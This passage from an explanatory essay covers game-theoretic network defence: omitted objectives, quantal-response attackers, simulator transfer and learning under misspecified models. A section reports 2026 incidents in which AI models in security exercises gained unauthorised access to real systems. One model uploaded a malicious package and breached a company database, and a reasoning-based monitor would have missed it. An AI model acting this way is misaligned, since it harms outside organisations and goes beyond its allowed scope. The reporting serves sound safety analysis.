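A common objection is that all these methods need a set of possible objectives, so they leave any unlisted concern unprotected. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2017) makes the general point that a defence algorithm "can only be as good as the game it receives as input".

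Host C tests how these methods handle an omission, because the designers forgot its backups. Its written value is 1/2 and its real value is 10. Suppose the owner allows for error by putting C's value between 0 and 1. The worst-case rule then covers C one time in seven, and blue still loses about 8.6 on average if red attacks it. Minimizing regret over the same range also leaves out a value of 10, and a Pareto frontier has no objective for backups unless somebody adds one. Inverse reward design needs a prior that includes the true reward, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the same requirement. If the prior rules out the possibility that backups matter, no written reward can restore that possibility.

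The objection is weaker for harm caused by blue's own actions. A limit on the number of Restores also limits any harm that grows with that number, including harm nobody has thought of. Owners can list blue's actions, of which each agent in CAGE 4 has at most 242, much more easily than everything those actions might affect. The lava experiment is another partial answer, because the robot avoided a danger that its designer had forgotten. But the robot needed observations in which lava looked different, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a poor choice of features could leave the true reward outside the set of candidates.

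Human review is one reply to the objection, because a person who sees red approaching the backup server may recognise the danger without having listed it beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. But reviewers have limited time, and red can waste it with false alerts. Silva's study includes a gate meant to pass uncertain decisions to a person, but its confidence threshold was zero in the reported test, so low confidence could never trigger it. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether review helps.

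An agent that is uncertain of its objective can also fall back on a conservative default. A robot in a grid world can stay where it is when it doesn't know what its designer wants, but a network defender that does nothing leaves red free to continue. In Silva's tests, doing nothing lost the defender 6,792 points. Even in the grid world, the robot did better when it fell back on behaviour similar to what had worked in training than when it stayed put. A network defender could similarly use the organisation's usual response to a familiar incident, provided red can't exploit its predictability.

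Blue can also prefer actions that are easy to undo. In CAGE 4, it can reopen blocked traffic in one step, while a Restore takes the machine offline for five steps. If a block causes users a loss of *h* per step that nobody predicted, and somebody notices after *T* steps, reopening the connection limits the total loss to about *hT*. This works only for harm that blue causes and can reverse, so it wouldn't recover backups that red destroys on host C.

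## Opponents, actions and networks the model leaves out

Even with the right objective, an owner relies on the model's description of red and of the network. In a zero-sum game, a minimax strategy limits blue's average loss however red chooses among its modeled actions. This guarantee holds even if, as critics often point out, real attackers aren't perfectly rational. It can fail if the model leaves out an action that red could take or if the simulator is inaccurate.

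### When blue needs red to be rational

If red makes mistakes in a zero-sum game, a minimax defender at worst fails to exploit them. A Stackelberg defender in a general-sum game, however, depends on red being rational. In the version of the two-host game where red gains 3 from A or 1 from B and blue loses 3 or 6 respectively, blue's best commitment is to cover A 75 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.75. That forecast assumes that red attacks A when both hosts offer it the same expected gain, and it also fails if red makes mistakes.

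The standard model of a fallible attacker is quantal response. If *U*ᵢ is red's expected payoff from attacking target *i*, red attacks it with probability

*q*ᵢ = exp(*λU*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*λU*ₖ)

When *λ* is zero, red picks targets at random. As *λ* grows, red's choices approach a best response. In between, red makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. These are blue's average losses in the general-sum game:

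| How often blue covers A | Perfectly rational red | Quantal response, *λ* = 1 | Red that does blue the most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (best commitment) | 0.75 | 2.63 | 4.50 |
| 46% (best against *λ* = 1) | 1.62 | 1.89 | 2.76 |
| 33% (smallest worst-case loss) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the zero-sum version, blue could also try to exploit red's mistakes. Against a quantal-response attacker with *λ* = 1, covering A 88 per cent of the time would lower blue's loss from 0.75 to 0.69. But against an attacker who made no mistakes, the same strategy would raise blue's loss to 0.88.

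### Experiments with people

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested these models on online workers. The workers played a game based on Los Angeles airport, in which three guards protected eight gates and the player chose one gate to attack. The screen showed each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard, which was all players needed to find the best response. Between 80 and 91 people played each of 70 games, and each point was worth a cent.

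On average, 67 per cent of players did not choose the gate a perfectly rational attacker would. Quantal response was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the most popular gate, because its most likely choice is always the rational one. But it was much better at predicting how attacks would spread over the gates, which made it useful to blue. Defences based on it earned significantly more than the perfect-rationality defence in six of seven sets of payoffs.

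In all seven, they also earned significantly more than maximin, which maximises blue's own worst-case payoff. Maximin usually did best against the individual player who harmed blue most, as expected.

Some players made large mistakes. One gate offered them a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, and two defences that allowed only for small mistakes covered it at most 5 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of players still attacked it, and blue lost 6 points whenever it was unguarded.

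Experts made mistakes too. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) ran 11,102 games with 547 people, including current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. The estimated *λ* was 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for the experts. At those values, when one gate is worth one point less than another, workers attack it 46 per cent as often as the better gate, and experts 40 per cent as often.

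Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the expected payoff in the formula with a weighted sum of a gate's coverage, reward and penalty. The new version fitted players' choices in 51 per cent of the test games, compared with 8 per cent for the original. A defence based on the new version beat the perfect-rationality defence against the experts in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant in 19 of them.

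The behavioural model's advantage over a robust defence was less secure. The robust defence only ensures that when red makes a mistake, blue loses no more than red does. It doesn't predict red's behaviour. Against online workers, whose data had been used to build the behavioural model, the model did significantly better in 13 sets of payoffs and worse in one. Against the experts, it did significantly better in six and worse in three. A behavioural model can therefore lose much of its advantage when the attackers change.

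Relying on an opponent's mistakes is riskier with trained agents, because a red agent can keep training until it stops making the mistakes that blue learned to exploit. An and Tambe assume that terrorists, for whom one attack ends the game, plan carefully. They assume less planning by poachers, who strike repeatedly and leave records that rangers can learn from. An intruder who tries the same attack on thousands of networks is closer to a poacher. But a tester should not count on mistakes from a red agent trained against one frozen defender, because that agent is closer to a terrorist who plans carefully.

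### Language models against the equilibrium

The best language models now make few mistakes of this kind. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played 27 solved games against an equilibrium strategy, and the frontier models broke even. GPT-6 Astra picked an action with zero regret 99 per cent of the time, meaning no other action would have earned more on average against that strategy. Most other frontier models picked such an action 87 to 95 per cent of the time on the hardest games.

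However, GPT-6 Astra does not randomise as the equilibrium does, and zero regret against an equilibrium opponent can't show whether another opponent could exploit this. In the two-host game, for example, a blue agent that always covers B has zero regret against red's equilibrium mixture but would lose 3 to a red agent that adapted.

Quantal response is a poor description of players that are too predictable. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates the formula's noise parameter, *λ*, from language models' choices, as Yang and colleagues did for people. But when two actions have equal payoffs, the formula predicts that each will be chosen equally often, whatever the value of *λ*, so it cannot represent a model that always picks the same one.

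A model may fail to mix because it can't work out the right probabilities or because it can't follow them. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) scores the probabilities that a model writes down, which are weak evidence of whether the model would act on them. The design of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) can separate the two problems. In one task the model plays a game whose equilibrium is mixed, and in another it receives a distribution and only has to follow it. The model does both with and without a tool for drawing random numbers.

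A tester could do the same with a blue agent by giving it the minimax probabilities and counting how often it makes each choice over many episodes. If its choices don't match the probabilities it was given, the problem is easy to fix by having an ordinary program make the random draw.

### Actions outside the test

A guarantee against every listed attack does not cover an unlisted one, such as a simultaneous attack on both hosts. In a pure simulator, red can do only what the code defines, so the software enforces the list. A language model on real or emulated machines can run almost any command, so whether red stays within the list depends on the barrier around the test network.

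*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which that barrier was missing. They occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a target machine to retrieve hidden data, not in red-versus-blue tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. Across seven runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

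In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model inferred that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it found that it wasn't.

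Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

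Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Meta confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google also confirmed a breakout, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). Fixing misconfigurations would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

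In the language of the game, the organisations that suffered these attacks were not players, and their losses appeared in nobody's payoff table. Suppose red takes an unlisted action with probability *u*, and that such an action causes a loss of at most *H*. If blue otherwise plays a minimax strategy with value *v*, the average loss is at most

(1 − *u*)*v* + *uH*

This limit is valid, but *u* depends on how red behaves, and a rate of 80 or 30 per cent in one re-creation is a poor estimate of *u* for a different exercise.

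The better fix is to enforce the list. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended. Stating the scope would also have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often in reruns with clues that it had no authorisation. Monitoring also helps, but one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks where the traffic goes would not depend on that reasoning.

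### Moving an attacker to another simulator

A model that includes every action still gives the wrong answer if the simulator gets the actions' effects wrong. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulators and real networks into errors in the simulated network and errors in how the designers set up the task. An agent may learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. If the simulator leaves out ordinary users, blue may also learn a defence that blocks their traffic.

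One way to look for such dependence is to move a trained agent to another simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained red agents on Cyberwheel and ran them on other simulators without retraining. They translated each simulator's observations into a common description of how far red had progressed on each host. The agent then chose which host to advance on, and the system translated that choice into an action in the new simulator. Some versions also used a neural network encoder to make observations from the two simulators statistically similar.

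These are the results for NetSecGame, the simulator that most resembled Cyberwheel:

| Red agent | Wins on Cyberwheel | Wins on NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% |
| Moved without a common description | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Common description | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Common description and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An almost perfect attacker lost more than half its wins in a similar simulator. For a tester, this matters more than the result Saika and colleagues emphasise, which is that the encoder reduced the drop between simulators by 70 per cent. The encoder did this by making the agent worse on Cyberwheel, without improving it on NetSecGame. The comparison lacks an attacker trained on NetSecGame itself, so it doesn't show how far the transferred agents were from a best response.

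The encoder did matter on CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. The agent with the encoder won all 20 of its episodes there, while the agent with only the common description won none and did essentially nothing. These results come from a single network in which the machines form a chain.

There is much less evidence about real networks. Saika and colleagues compared the transferred agents with one that ran on emulated machines, and found that the agents used five types of action in similar proportions. But two agents can use the same proportions of actions in a different order or on the wrong hosts. The researchers have yet to run full tests on emulated machines, and they list obstacles that simulators leave out, such as exploits that don't match the installed software and services that respond differently each time. They also transferred only attackers, so the study doesn't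 show whether a defender that is hard to exploit in one simulator is also hard to exploit in another.

### Learning while the model is wrong

Blue could instead correct its model while defending the network. In 2017, security researchers first took the NotPetya malware for ransomware, and many organisations responded as if the attackers wanted money. The attackers' aim was destruction, and the mistake delayed an effective response. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate a defender that learns even if none of the models it considers is true.

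Their game is zero-sum. Red tries to compromise servers, and blue can recover them all at once, which interrupts service. Blue sees only intrusion alerts, while red sees everything. At each step, blue uses the latest alerts to update the probabilities of its candidate models and draws one of them. It then acts as if that model were true, simulating a few steps ahead in it to improve on a basic strategy.

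If the true model isn't among the candidates, blue can't learn it. Blue's beliefs instead concentrate on the candidate that fits best, meaning the one with the smallest average value of

ln(probability of the observation under the true model / probability under the candidate)

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for players whose models of the game may be wrong. Each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the best fit to what it observes among the models it considers possible. The fit depends on what both players do, because their actions determine what each observes. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' models are correctly specified.

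The best-fitting model can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that 30 per cent of alerts are real, but blue considers only two possibilities, 10 per cent and 60 per cent. Responding to an alert carries a loss of 1 and ignoring a real attack a loss of 5, so blue should respond whenever the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. Blue learns afterwards whether each alert was real. By the formula, the discrepancy is about 0.15 for the 10 per cent model and 0.18 for the 60 per cent model. Blue therefore becomes ever more certain of the 10 per cent model and ignores every alert, for an average loss of 1.5 per alert. Under the 60 per cent model, which fits worse, it would respond to every alert and lose only 1 each time.

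A red agent that knew blue's candidate models could attack without changing blue's behaviour as long as no more than about 31 per cent of alerts were real, because the 60 per cent model fits better only above that rate. Hammar and colleagues do assume that red knows blue's conjectures.

Blue's beliefs provably converge to the best fit once the true game stops changing. Play may never settle even then, but if it does, it reaches a version of Berk-Nash equilibrium. Neither result limits blue's loss in the true game, as a minimax strategy would. The guarantee that looking ahead won't make blue's strategy worse holds only under blue's own model.

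A second guarantee, on how close blue gets to the best possible response, requires the model to predict the game correctly for as many steps as blue looks ahead. It limits blue's shortfall to the basic strategy's error multiplied by 2*γ*ˡ/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor and *l* is the number of steps. With *γ* = 0.9, this factor is 18 for one step and falls below 1 only at 29 steps, while the computing time grows exponentially with *l*. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a planner that language models can use, states more generally that none of the planner's guarantees hold if the planner's model is outright misspecified.

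Hammar and colleagues tested their method on data from a virtual copy of a 64-server network. In simulations, blue needed five steps to identify which of two possible distances ahead red was planning, and 18 steps to identify the number of users. Its beliefs also settled when the true chance of a successful attack was not among the candidates, but not when the number of users changed at every step. Blue performed worse as the error in its model grew.

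The researchers also ran blue on the virtual network itself, against an attacker with a fixed strategy. Halfway through the test, the pattern of alerts changed, and blue adapted. It was among the best at both blocking attacks and letting legitimate traffic through, while each of two standard settings of the Snort intrusion-prevention system did well on only one of these. Blue's candidate models included the correct one both before and after the change, so the test shows that blue can recognise a change it has a model for. The evidence that it can learn without a correct model comes only from the simulations.
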